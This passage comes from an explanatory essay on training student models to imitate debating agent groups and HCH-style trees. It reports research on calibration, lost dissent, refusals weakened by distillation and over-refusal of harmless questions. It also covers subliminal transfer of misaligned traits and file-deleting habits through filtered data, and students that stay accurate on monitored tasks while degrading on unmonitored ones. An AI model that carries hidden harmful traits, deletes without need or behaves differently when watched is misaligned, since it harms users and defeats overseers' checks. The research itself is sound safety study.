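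The student consists of two models with 3 billion parameters each, one to write subquestions and one to answer them. Aluru and colleagues trained it to write fluently, recognise correct steps in the graph, score good reasoning above bad, and keep the two models' internal representations similar. They report that the student kept 88 per cent of the group's accuracy with 6 billion parameters instead of 40 billion. They tested it on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several unstated steps, and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

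| System | StrategyQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Group of five agents | 84.2% | 76.4% |
| One 8-billion model trained on the task | 77.9% | 69.4% |
| The distilled student | 74.6% | 66.1% |
| One 3-billion model trained on the task | 67.9% | 62.4% |

The figure of 88 per cent overstates how close the student is to the group, because random guessing alone gets about half of yes-or-no questions right and a quarter of questions with four options. The student kept about 72 per cent of the group's advantage over guessing on StrategyQA and 80 per cent on MMLU.

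The reduction in size is also smaller than it sounds, because all five agents were the same 8-billion-parameter model given different instructions, and the 40 billion counts its parameters five times. A single copy of that model, trained on the task without debates, reached about 92 per cent of the group's accuracy and beat the student by 3.3 points on both tests. The student clearly beat the single 3-billion model, but the student also had twice as many parameters. The results, all from a single run, show that a small student can become fairly accurate by learning from debates, but not how much of the group's deliberation it kept.

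### Repetition in the record

A student model trained on a group's discussions may learn little from much of what the group writes. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Overtaught, Underlearned*, compared several ways to learn from the same recorded discussions among GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. They grouped correct solutions that the student encoded similarly and trained it on a few representatives, which cut the training examples by nearly 40 per cent. Average accuracy stayed within half a point of MAGDi, an earlier method that uses all the correct solutions.

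The trained student still missed some of its training questions, even though the discussions contained correct solutions. Zhou and colleagues had it attempt every question alone, then used its mistakes to choose which discussions to revisit. The student wrote new lessons from those discussions, and the researchers trained it on the lessons that passed their checks. This raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to 74.3 per cent, about 4.5 points above MAGDi.

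For a deliberation tree, this suggests testing the student without its helpers after each round and spending more human time on the questions it misses. But the method only finds mistakes that can be checked against an answer key. It could also discard a rare objection as a repetition if the objection is worded like the majority view.

A group can also teach a student that doesn't read its discussion. In *MAD-OPD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the student writes an answer or takes a step in a task, and two larger models debate what it should have done. Training then moves the student's word-by-word predictions towards those the teachers make after their debate. With teachers of 14 and 8 billion parameters, a 4-billion-parameter student scored 2.4 per cent higher on tool-use tasks and 3.7 per cent higher on programming than one taught by the stronger teacher alone. This resembles what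 HCH training would do, because the student learns from conclusions that depend on help it doesn't have.

### Training on how to split a question

A student can also learn to run the tree instead of replacing it. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) give a model a programming environment that stores a long document as data. The main model sees only a short description of the document and its length. It writes code to look at parts of the document, sends pieces to other model calls with a question about each, and combines the answers. Those calls can sometimes make further calls.

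To teach this to a small model, Qwen3-8B, the researchers recorded a 480-billion-parameter model working in the environment. They discarded attempts that scored zero or ended after one step, which left about 1,000. Each example paired everything that had happened so far with the main model's next move. Training covered only the main model's moves, because answering a question as a helper is much like answering any other question. Across four tasks, the trained model scored a median of 28 per cent higher than it had in the same environment before training, and it worked more than three times as fast.

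This is close to imitating a single node of the tree, and it needs far less data than imitating the whole tree's answers. But the student also learns the teacher's errors. The large model confused two ways of submitting a final answer, making one error in 16 per cent of its steps and a related one in 13 per cent. These errors followed a simple pattern, so the researchers could write a program to correct them before training, which greatly improved the student. A tendency to split questions in a subtly misleading way would be much harder to find and correct.

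Splitting a problem well is difficult even for strong models. On a test of long chains of reasoning, GPT-5.2 solved 39 per cent of problems by itself, 51 per cent when it could call helpers, and 66 per cent when it also had hints on how to split the problems. On the mathematics problems, calling helpers without hints reduced its score from 26 per cent to 6 per cent.

Extra levels of helpers are useful only if the model can manage them reliably. On a task that requires comparing many pairs of entries, GPT-5's score rose from 44 without helpers to 76 with three levels. The 480-billion-parameter model often made coding errors, which its helpers then repeated. Its score on questions about software fell from 66 without helpers to 44 with three levels.

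An overseer of such a system can read the code, the subquestions and the answers, and can stop a helper before it acts, which is an advantage over a student trained to imitate the whole tree. But a single task can involve thousands of calls, so another model would probably have to do most of the reading. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab say that ways to build guardrails for these systems remain "highly underexplored".

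### Reasons that people can read

Most of these studies judge their students by accuracy on questions with known answers. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation* that a model trained on debates can keep its performance on monitored tasks while becoming less reliable on related, unmonitored ones. Accuracy also doesn't show whether the student kept the features of deliberation that let people check an answer.

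Researchers have only partly measured one of these features, readable reasoning. Luo and colleagues had a language model grade the written reasoning of a 0.6-billion-parameter student model. Training with step-by-step scoring raised the student's grade for checking intermediate steps from 2.41 to 4.07 and its grade for coherence from 1.88 to 3.96. Its grade for finding errors rose much less, from 1.97 to 2.78.

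These grades measure how the reasoning reads, not whether it produced the answer. In one example, the student correctly adds up coloured eggs, then writes that its reasoning is correct and matches the problem. A student can learn to write that sentence without learning to check anything. To test whether the student really checks its work, researchers could insert an error into its reasoning and see whether it notices, or change a step and see whether the answer changes.

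The student in *SMAGDi* writes out more intermediate steps. Given the question of whether Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, it writes subquestions about what counts as his success, what he did in the region, and whether the region helped him directly or indirectly. It describes the direct contribution as minimal but still answers "true", so a reader can see where a judgement came in. Aluru and colleagues didn't measure whether the subquestions were good or whether the final answer depended on them. *Recursive Language Models* provides stronger evidence of dependence, because the main model has to call a helper to get the helper's answer, although it can ignore that answer.

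### Doubt that the student can't inherit

A good adviser is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. Discussion among copies of one model can weaken this link between confidence and accuracy before any student learns from them. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares debate with a control in which each copy revises its answer alone. On hard general-knowledge questions, copies of a Qwen model that worked alone were 4.2 points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. After debate, the difference was 1.4 points. In the most extreme case, a Ministral model reported 98 per cent confidence on arithmetic problems after debate but got 14 per cent of them right.

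*MAD-OPD* gives more weight to teachers that report more confidence after their debate, but its formula makes the effect small. If one teacher reports 100 per cent confidence and the other reports 80, the first gets about 55 per cent of the weight and the second about 45. Mistaken confidence therefore can't do much damage through the weights, though the student still learns from whatever the teachers predict.

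Distillation can itself add overconfidence. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies student models that learn from a teacher with extra information, such as a worked solution. In its experiments, the teacher and student are the same model, but only the teacher is given the extra information. The teacher is confident because it has the solution, and the student learns to sound equally confident without it. In one experiment on science questions, training raised a model's accuracy from 31 to 49 per cent and its stated confidence from 90 to 97 per cent.

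Hugh has a similar advantage over his student. Suppose he would be right 60 per cent of the time alone and 95 per cent with his helpers, and he accurately states his confidence as 95 per cent. A student that copies this confidence but is right only 80 per cent of the time is overconfident by 15 points, even though Hugh was honest. The helpers in HCH provide more thinking rather than access to hidden answers, so a perfect student could justify the same confidence. The overconfidence grows with the gap between student and teacher.

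Zhang, Peng and colleagues fix much of this by training confidence separately. The student attempts each question several times, a checker marks the attempts, and the proportion the student gets right replaces the confidence it would have copied. In the same science experiment, average confidence fell to 38 per cent, about 12 points below the student's accuracy. On questions about using software tools, average confidence ended within a point of accuracy. The fix works best where a checker exists, but one rarely exists for the questions people would most want to ask HCH. For questions without a checker, the researchers suggest using agreement among the student's answers, but copies of one model often agree on a mistake.

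Researchers have measured calibrated doubt after distillation, but the teacher was a single model with extra information. It is still an open question whether a student model keeps the doubt that a group reaches by arguing.

### Lost facts and lost dissent

A group may also lose important facts and objections before it produces anything for a student to learn. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) broke 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 news stories into short facts. A model marked a fact as critical if omitting it could change how someone judges the issue. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no, and the agents then discussed the issue for three rounds.

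By the end, between 22 and 72 per cent of the critical facts had disappeared from every agent's answer, depending on the model, the topic and who could read whose messages. The agents' positions also became more alike. Most of the loss came from interaction. On the news stories, a group of GPT-4.1 agents lost 68 per cent of the critical facts when they could all read one another's messages, compared with 19 per cent when they wrote three rounds without reading one another's.

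The facts that survived tended to be more general. Another model, GPT-5, rated the facts that remained anywhere in the group as giving a misleading picture of 65 per cent of the dilemmas and 58 per cent of the news stories. In 59 to 76 per cent of cases, the final majority matched the answer the underlying model gave when asked directly, so the agents' agreement was partly a return to the answers the model already tended to give.

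Telling the group's agents to be stubborn preserved disagreement but hardly any more facts. Groups that mixed GPT, Gemini and Qwen models kept 60 per cent of the critical facts, compared with 36 per cent for groups that mixed GPT versions. Connecting the agents in a tree, instead of letting every agent read everything, made little difference for Gemini and Qwen but made GPT-4.1 lose more facts.

These results probably overstate the danger for HCH. Hugh's helpers answer different questions and don't need to agree. Some loss is also unavoidable, since no one at the top of a tree could read every fact below. The model's labels for critical facts are imperfect too, since human reviewers agreed with them only 77 per cent of the time. But Hugh does condense his helpers' answers at every level, and the models that summarised books for OpenAI could lose a major theme this way.

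What a student model learns from such a group depends on which part of the record it is trained on. If it is trained only on the final round, it learns to give a general answer that leaves out the awkward facts. If it is trained on the whole discussion, its training data at least includes those facts and the early objections. *AgentArk*'s filter would then remove the reasoning of any agent whose final answer differed from the answer key. This makes sense in arithmetic, but a moral dilemma has no answer key, and a filter that used the group's consensus instead would remove the dissent.

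Dissent can also survive in a form that is hard to see. Suppose two of five agents oppose a plan and the student learns equally from all five. Log loss is then lowest when the student opposes the plan 40 per cent of the time. Someone who asks once will hear one confident view and not learn that there was another. If the student always gives its most likely answer, it will never oppose the plan. To keep the disagreement visible, the training answers would have to describe it, for example by reporting the minority's view and its reasons.

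Human teachers wouldn't remove this problem. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) reports that most demographic groups considered unsafe some material that the majority had labelled safe. A model trained on the majority's labels would not learn about those objections. A tree that took a vote at each node would hide dissent in the same way, even if voting made its answers more reliable.

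*AgentArk*, *SMAGDi*, *Overtaught, Underlearned* and *MAD-OPD* don't measure whether a student keeps a group's dissent or its critical facts. Their benchmarks mostly have one right answer, so a dissenting view usually counts as an error. Researchers could test this directly by training a student on discussions like those of Wan and colleagues, where they know every fact and starting position. They would then give the student new dilemmas and count the critical facts and opposing views in its answers. Comparing it with a second student, trained on answers from agents that never spoke to one another, would show whether any loss came from the discussion or from distillation.

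## Whether safe behaviour and hidden traits pass from teacher to student

A tree of careful humans would refuse some requests and avoid insults and stereotypes, whatever question it was working on. A safe student needs to learn these habits without also learning any bad habits its teacher has. Experiments in which one model teaches another suggest that a student can become less careful while learning from harmless material, and that it can acquire a teacher's bad habit from material where nobody can detect it.

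### Toxicity, stereotypes and refusals

In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested four small models that had learned step-by-step reasoning from the larger DeepSeek-R1. They compared each student with an ordinary instruction-following model of the same family and size, which may not be the exact model the student started from.

In one test, the models continued 1,200 sentence openings chosen to provoke offensive text, and a program scored the results for toxicity. With a neutral system prompt (the standing instruction given to a model before each conversation), the average score was 20.3 per cent for the students and 17.7 per cent for the comparison models. In another test, the models had to agree or disagree with statements such as "Rich people are smelly". The students gave stereotyped responses 10.50 per cent of the time, compared with 4.91 per cent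 for the comparison models.

These averages hide large differences between the students:

| Student | Toxicity, comparison model | Toxicity, student | Stereotyping, comparison model | Stereotyping, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 11.9% | 23.3% | 16% | 39% |
| Qwen 7B | 32.6% | 15.7% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama 8B | 8.1% | 19.7% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen 14B | 27.4% | 22.4% | 0% | 0% |

The smallest student accounts for almost all of the rise in stereotyping. Average toxicity stayed close to the baseline because two students were worse than their comparison models and two were better. The comparison models' scores ranged from 8 to 33 per cent, and the students' from 16 to 23. Training may have moved the students towards the level of their shared teacher, but Kini and colleagues didn't test the teacher, so it is unclear which faults came from it and which developed in training.

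The students became worse at refusing harmful requests and also refused more harmless ones. On requests for harmful help, the safety score fell from 80 to 20 per cent. The students also refused to judge 32 per cent of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5 per cent for the comparison models. They were better at protecting private information. After reading three examples of how to decline, they leaked it 5 per cent of the time instead of 22. A test of one safe behaviour is therefore a poor guide to whether the others survived.

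### Losing refusals on harmless lessons

A student model can become less likely to refuse harmful requests even when its training data contains no harmful examples. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained students on harmless everyday instructions, using three pairs of models, each with a larger teacher and a smaller student from the same family. The training score gave equal weight to matching the reference answers and matching the teacher's word probabilities. They then gave the students harmful requests from four safety tests.

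The table shows, for each student, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the test where that student got worst. "Chat format" means the training text included the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply.

| Student and test | Before training | Trained on reference answers only, chat format | Distilled, chat format | Distilled, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
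| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

Refusals in Gemma and Qwen weakened about as much without a teacher as with one, so further training was enough to weaken them. Llama's refusals weakened considerably more with a teacher. Plain text prevented most of the damage in Gemma and Qwen, but Llama still complied more than twice as often as before.

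Gemma complied with 51.4 per cent of the SORRY-Bench requests when both teacher and student used the chat format, compared with 18.3 per cent when only the student used it and 16.9 per cent when only the teacher did. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's training format is the main cause, but their figures suggest that the combination matters more.

Most questions in the training loop for HCH would also be harmless. While learning to answer questions about buses, a student could therefore become more willing to help with dangerous requests that Hugh would have refused. To preserve his caution, the training data would probably have to include dangerous requests and his refusals.

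### Teachers that demonstrate safety

Deliberative alignment is a training method that includes such demonstrations. A reasoning model reads a harmful or harmless request with the relevant safety rules, then writes its reasoning and a reply. A separate model filters out bad examples. The student trains on the remaining reasoning and replies without seeing the rules, so it has to learn to recall and apply them.

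Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tried this with seven teachers of up to 70 billion parameters and six students of 0.5 to 14 billion. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful replies to the training requests, but their students weren't consistently safer. Some weaker teachers made certain students safer than stronger teachers did. However, a 14-billion-parameter student that learned from a weak 1.5-billion-parameter teacher lost about half of its general ability.

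The students also responded inconsistently to the same request. When Pathmanathan and Huang sampled eight replies to each harmful request, many of the requests that had first produced an unsafe reply produced a safe one more than half the time. The unsafe replies tended to be closer to what the student's original model would have written, in both word probabilities and internal representations.

Pathmanathan and Huang used this pattern to choose the reply, out of the eight, whose internal representation was least like the original model's. This reduced successful attacks by an average of 28 to 35 per cent on three tests. The improvement came from choosing among replies after training, not from distillation. It supports the idea that much of the remaining unsafe behaviour comes from what the student learned before distillation. A student that imitates HCH would also have earlier training,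 probably on text from the internet, and behaviour learned then could return on questions where the imitation is weak.

### Learning a trait from unrelated data

A teacher's bad habits can be harder to keep out than they look. Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning in the journal Nature in April 2026. The basic experiment has five steps:

1. The researchers give a copy of a language model some trait, for example with a system prompt telling it that it loves owls. This copy is the teacher.
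2. The teacher writes something unrelated, such as continuations of lists of numbers.
3. A filter discards anything that refers to the trait. With number lists, it keeps only correctly formatted numbers.
4. Another copy of the original model, the student, trains on what remains. It never sees the system prompt.
5. The researchers ask the student neutral questions, such as what its favourite animal is.

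As a control, another copy trains on numbers written by the original model without the trait. This shows whether training on number lists alone can change a model's favourite animal. The Particle.news summary *Nature Study Finds 'Subliminal Learning' Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits* reports that students named owls over 60 per cent of the time, against a comparison figure of about 12 per cent. Code and written-out reasoning also carried traits.

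Harmful traits can pass from teacher to student too. According to Nature Asia's Japanese press notice (2026), students trained on a misaligned teacher's number lists gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations. The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student were the same model. According to the same notice, Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that traits such as a favourite animal are simple and that it is unclear how more complex traits might pass.

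The replication *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) found a strong effect in Qwen2.5 7B, a weaker one in Gemma 3 4B and almost none in Ministral 8B. Each teacher wrote 30,000 number lists, and students trained on 10,000 that passed the filter. In the most extreme case, a Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump mentioned him in 78 per cent of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control student.

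Political preferences passed from teacher to student more strongly than preferences for animals. Students whose teacher had a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers even named that animal less often than the control student did. Opening moves in chess also worked as training data, though less well than numbers.

van der Weijden and colleagues expected shorter numbers to weaken the effect by leaving less room for a hidden signal, but single digits carried the preferences better than three-digit numbers did. They also trained a simple classifier to tell a trait-carrying teacher's lists from ordinary ones. Shown one of each, it would pick the right one about 53 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. A human checking the lists would presumably do no better.

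### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical argument, which concerns one small training step by a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher. Let Δ be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be a table showing how much each output on the unrelated data responds to each weight. For a small change, the teacher's outputs differ from the original model's by JΔ. If the student takes a step of size η towards matching those outputs, its weights change by

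δ = η JᵀJΔ

Multiplying this change by the teacher's change, weight by weight, and adding up the results shows whether the two point in a similar direction:

Δ · δ = η ‖JΔ‖²

A square is never negative, so the student's step can't point away from the teacher's change, Δ. If the trait affects the unrelated outputs at all, the step points at least partly towards Δ. Since Δ produced the trait in the teacher, a small step in that direction tends to produce some of it in the student.

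*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that this depends on both models having the same J. For example, a teacher might have two weights, with its output rising by 2 for each unit of the first and by 1 for each unit of the second. If both weights have been raised by 0.1, the teacher's output is 0.3 higher, and training pushes a student with the same J to raise both weights too. Another student's output might rise by 2 for each unit of the first weight but fall by 3 for each unit of the second. To raise that student's output, training increases the first weight and lowers the second by more, so its weights move away from the teacher's change overall, even as it learns to match the teacher's output.

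The theorem covers only small changes near the shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee that later training steps keep moving the student towards the teacher. Giving the teacher a stronger trait can reduce the share of it that the student recovers, because the weights move too far for the approximation to hold. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) studied training over many steps in a network that recognises handwritten digits, and found that the gradient alignment lasted and contributed to the transfer.

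### Many weak pushes in one direction

In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism for subliminal learning in language models. They measure how much higher a number list's log probability is under the biased system prompt than under neutral ones. The average of this preference gap over the biased teacher's own lists equals the KL divergence between the biased and neutral answer distributions. This average is therefore positive whenever the prompt changes the distribution of answers, even if many individual lists have a negative gap.

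Hardly any single list has much effect on the student, so filtering individual lists is difficult. The correlation between a list's gap and the movement it caused towards the trait was between 0.05 and 0.27. To see the effect of many lists together, Liu and colleagues sorted them into ten groups by gap and trained a separate student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average gap and its student's total movement was between 0.77 and 0.85.

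In the main experiments, training raised Qwen's rate of naming owls from 1.1 to 30.7 per cent on average, with large differences between runs. It raised the rate of malicious replies from zero to 29.5 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B reached 17.8 per cent for owls but only 0.6 per cent for malicious replies. Penalising movement along the trait's direction during training cut Qwen's rates to 1.7 per cent for owls and 6.4 per cent for malicious replies, with almost no loss of accuracy on the numbers. However, designers can use this method only if they know which trait to look for.

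*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a related explanation. A steering vector is a fixed pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Students trained on a steered teacher's text acquire something close to its steering vector, even when the trait doesn't show in their own output. A behavioural test could therefore miss a change inside the student.

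*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest challenge. LoRA is a training method that saves compute by freezing a model's weights and learning a small correction to them. The rank of the correction limits its complexity. In the paper's experiments, traits passed best at intermediate ranks and did not pass at all when training could change every weight.

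The students also showed their teachers' traits only under a familiar system prompt. One student was trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, under a prompt that called the student ChatGPT. It named wolves in 98 per cent of its answers under that prompt, but in only 1 per cent under a prompt that called it Qwen. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behaviour.

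van der Weijden and colleagues and Liu and colleagues also used LoRA, so their results don't answer this objection. The original GPT-4.1 results might, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The one-step theorem doesn't require LoRA, but it gives only the direction of the student's movement, not whether the movement is large enough to affect behaviour. Anyone training an imitation of HCH would probably update every weight, and the effect might then be too small to notice. It may also need a lot of data, since demonstrations usually use tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

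### Agents that learn to delete things

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested for a more practical danger. They trained a teacher, based on Llama 3.1 8B, on 150 tasks in which the right response was to delete something. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for safe jobs, such as reading files and generating reports. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or used words such as "delete", "wipe" or "clean". They then trained a student, based on the same original model, on the remaining plans.

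The student then faced 100 tasks in which it could delete something or choose a milder action, such as archiving a file. In one version it only had to write a plan, while in another it acted step by step and could investigate first. Dang and colleagues used two control students to separate the effect of the teacher's habit from that of learning from short plans.

| Model | Plan begins with a destructive action | Step-by-step run begins with a destructive action | Step-by-step run destroys something |
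|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of a teacher trained on the same tasks with reversible actions | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deleting teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The first control student often chose to delete things even though its teacher did not. Dang and colleagues explain that short plans teach a student to commit to an action immediately. This effect nearly disappeared once the students could investigate, but the deleting teacher's effect remained.

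The size of the effect is uncertain. Three students of the deleting teacher, trained with different random choices, wrote destructive plans 8.8, 37.8 and 59.8 per cent of the time. When a task explicitly forbade deletion, the students almost always obeyed.

Dang and colleagues couldn't establish how the habit passed. The plans left after filtering looked harmless, and a language model that audited 1,200 of them flagged only one. The student may have learned the habit from which jobs were missing from its training data, because the filter discarded between 39 and 84 per cent of the deleting teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers'. But the habit also passed between larger models, where the filter kept most of the plans.

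Shared starting weights may not fully explain the transfer either. A Qwen student that learned from the Llama teacher wrote destructive plans 25.5 per cent of the time, compared with 16.2 per cent for the original Qwen model. This evidence is weak because one of the three Qwen students wrote such plans much less often than the original.

### Human teachers and model teachers

All of these teachers were language models, so any conclusion about HCH is an inference. Hugh shares no starting weights with the student, so the one-step argument doesn't apply to him. Experiments with unrelated models also suggest that he would pass on little in this way. Liu and colleagues trained students on another model's number lists, choosing for each student the lists that should have carried the trait best. Qwen gave malicious replies 45 per cent of the time after learning from a Qwen teacher, but less than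 1 per cent after learning from Llama or Gemma. A human presumably has even less in common with a model than two models have with each other.

In the first round, when Hugh answers alone, the main risk is therefore that the model imitates biases visible in his answers. Which answers are kept could still reveal something that no single answer does. For instance, if reviewers removed every answer in which he lost his temper, the questions missing from the data might show what annoys him.

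In later rounds, Hugh relies on copies of M(n), and M(n+1) may well start from the same original weights. If M(n) has acquired a bad trait, its answers could carry a signal that Hugh can't see. How much of this reaches the next model should depend on who writes the final answer:

| Who writes the training answers | Starting weights shared with the student | Likely risk of hidden transfer |
|---|---|---|
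| Hugh alone | None | Low |
| Hugh, putting his helpers' answers into his own words | Only the helpers' | Limited to what survives his rewriting |
| Hugh, copying his helpers' answers | The helpers' | Higher, depending on how much he copies |
| A model that predicts Hugh, built from the same original model | The predictor's and the helpers' | Highest |
| A model that predicts Hugh, with helpers, all from another family | None | Low, but perhaps not zero |

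Rewriting the text may help less than it seems, since Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which traits passed between copies of a model even after rewriting. The practical version of the loop is also vulnerable because a trained predictor does most of Hugh's work and could easily supply the tens of thousands of examples that subliminal learning seems to need. If the designers build the predictor from the same original model as the student, the student is in effect learning from another model, even if the predictor's answers look human.

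Restarting each student from the original weights limited drift in some experiments on repeated training, but it wouldn't prevent this, because the student would have exactly the starting point that the one-step argument requires. Using one family of models for the helpers and the predictor and another for the student should work better, although the Qwen student that learned from a Llama teacher suggests that some habits might still pass between families. The designers would also need a second family capable enough to learn from the first.

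A hidden channel could carry good traits as well as bad ones. The teachers in Budathoki and colleagues' experiments were larger than their students and so had different weights, which would have limited any hidden transfer of caution. In the HCH loop, M(n) and M(n+1) could share weights, and some of M(n)'s caution might pass to M(n+1) without appearing in the text. But Hugh couldn't tell from the text whether it carried caution or a fault. He would have to test M(n) thoroughly before training anything else on its answers.
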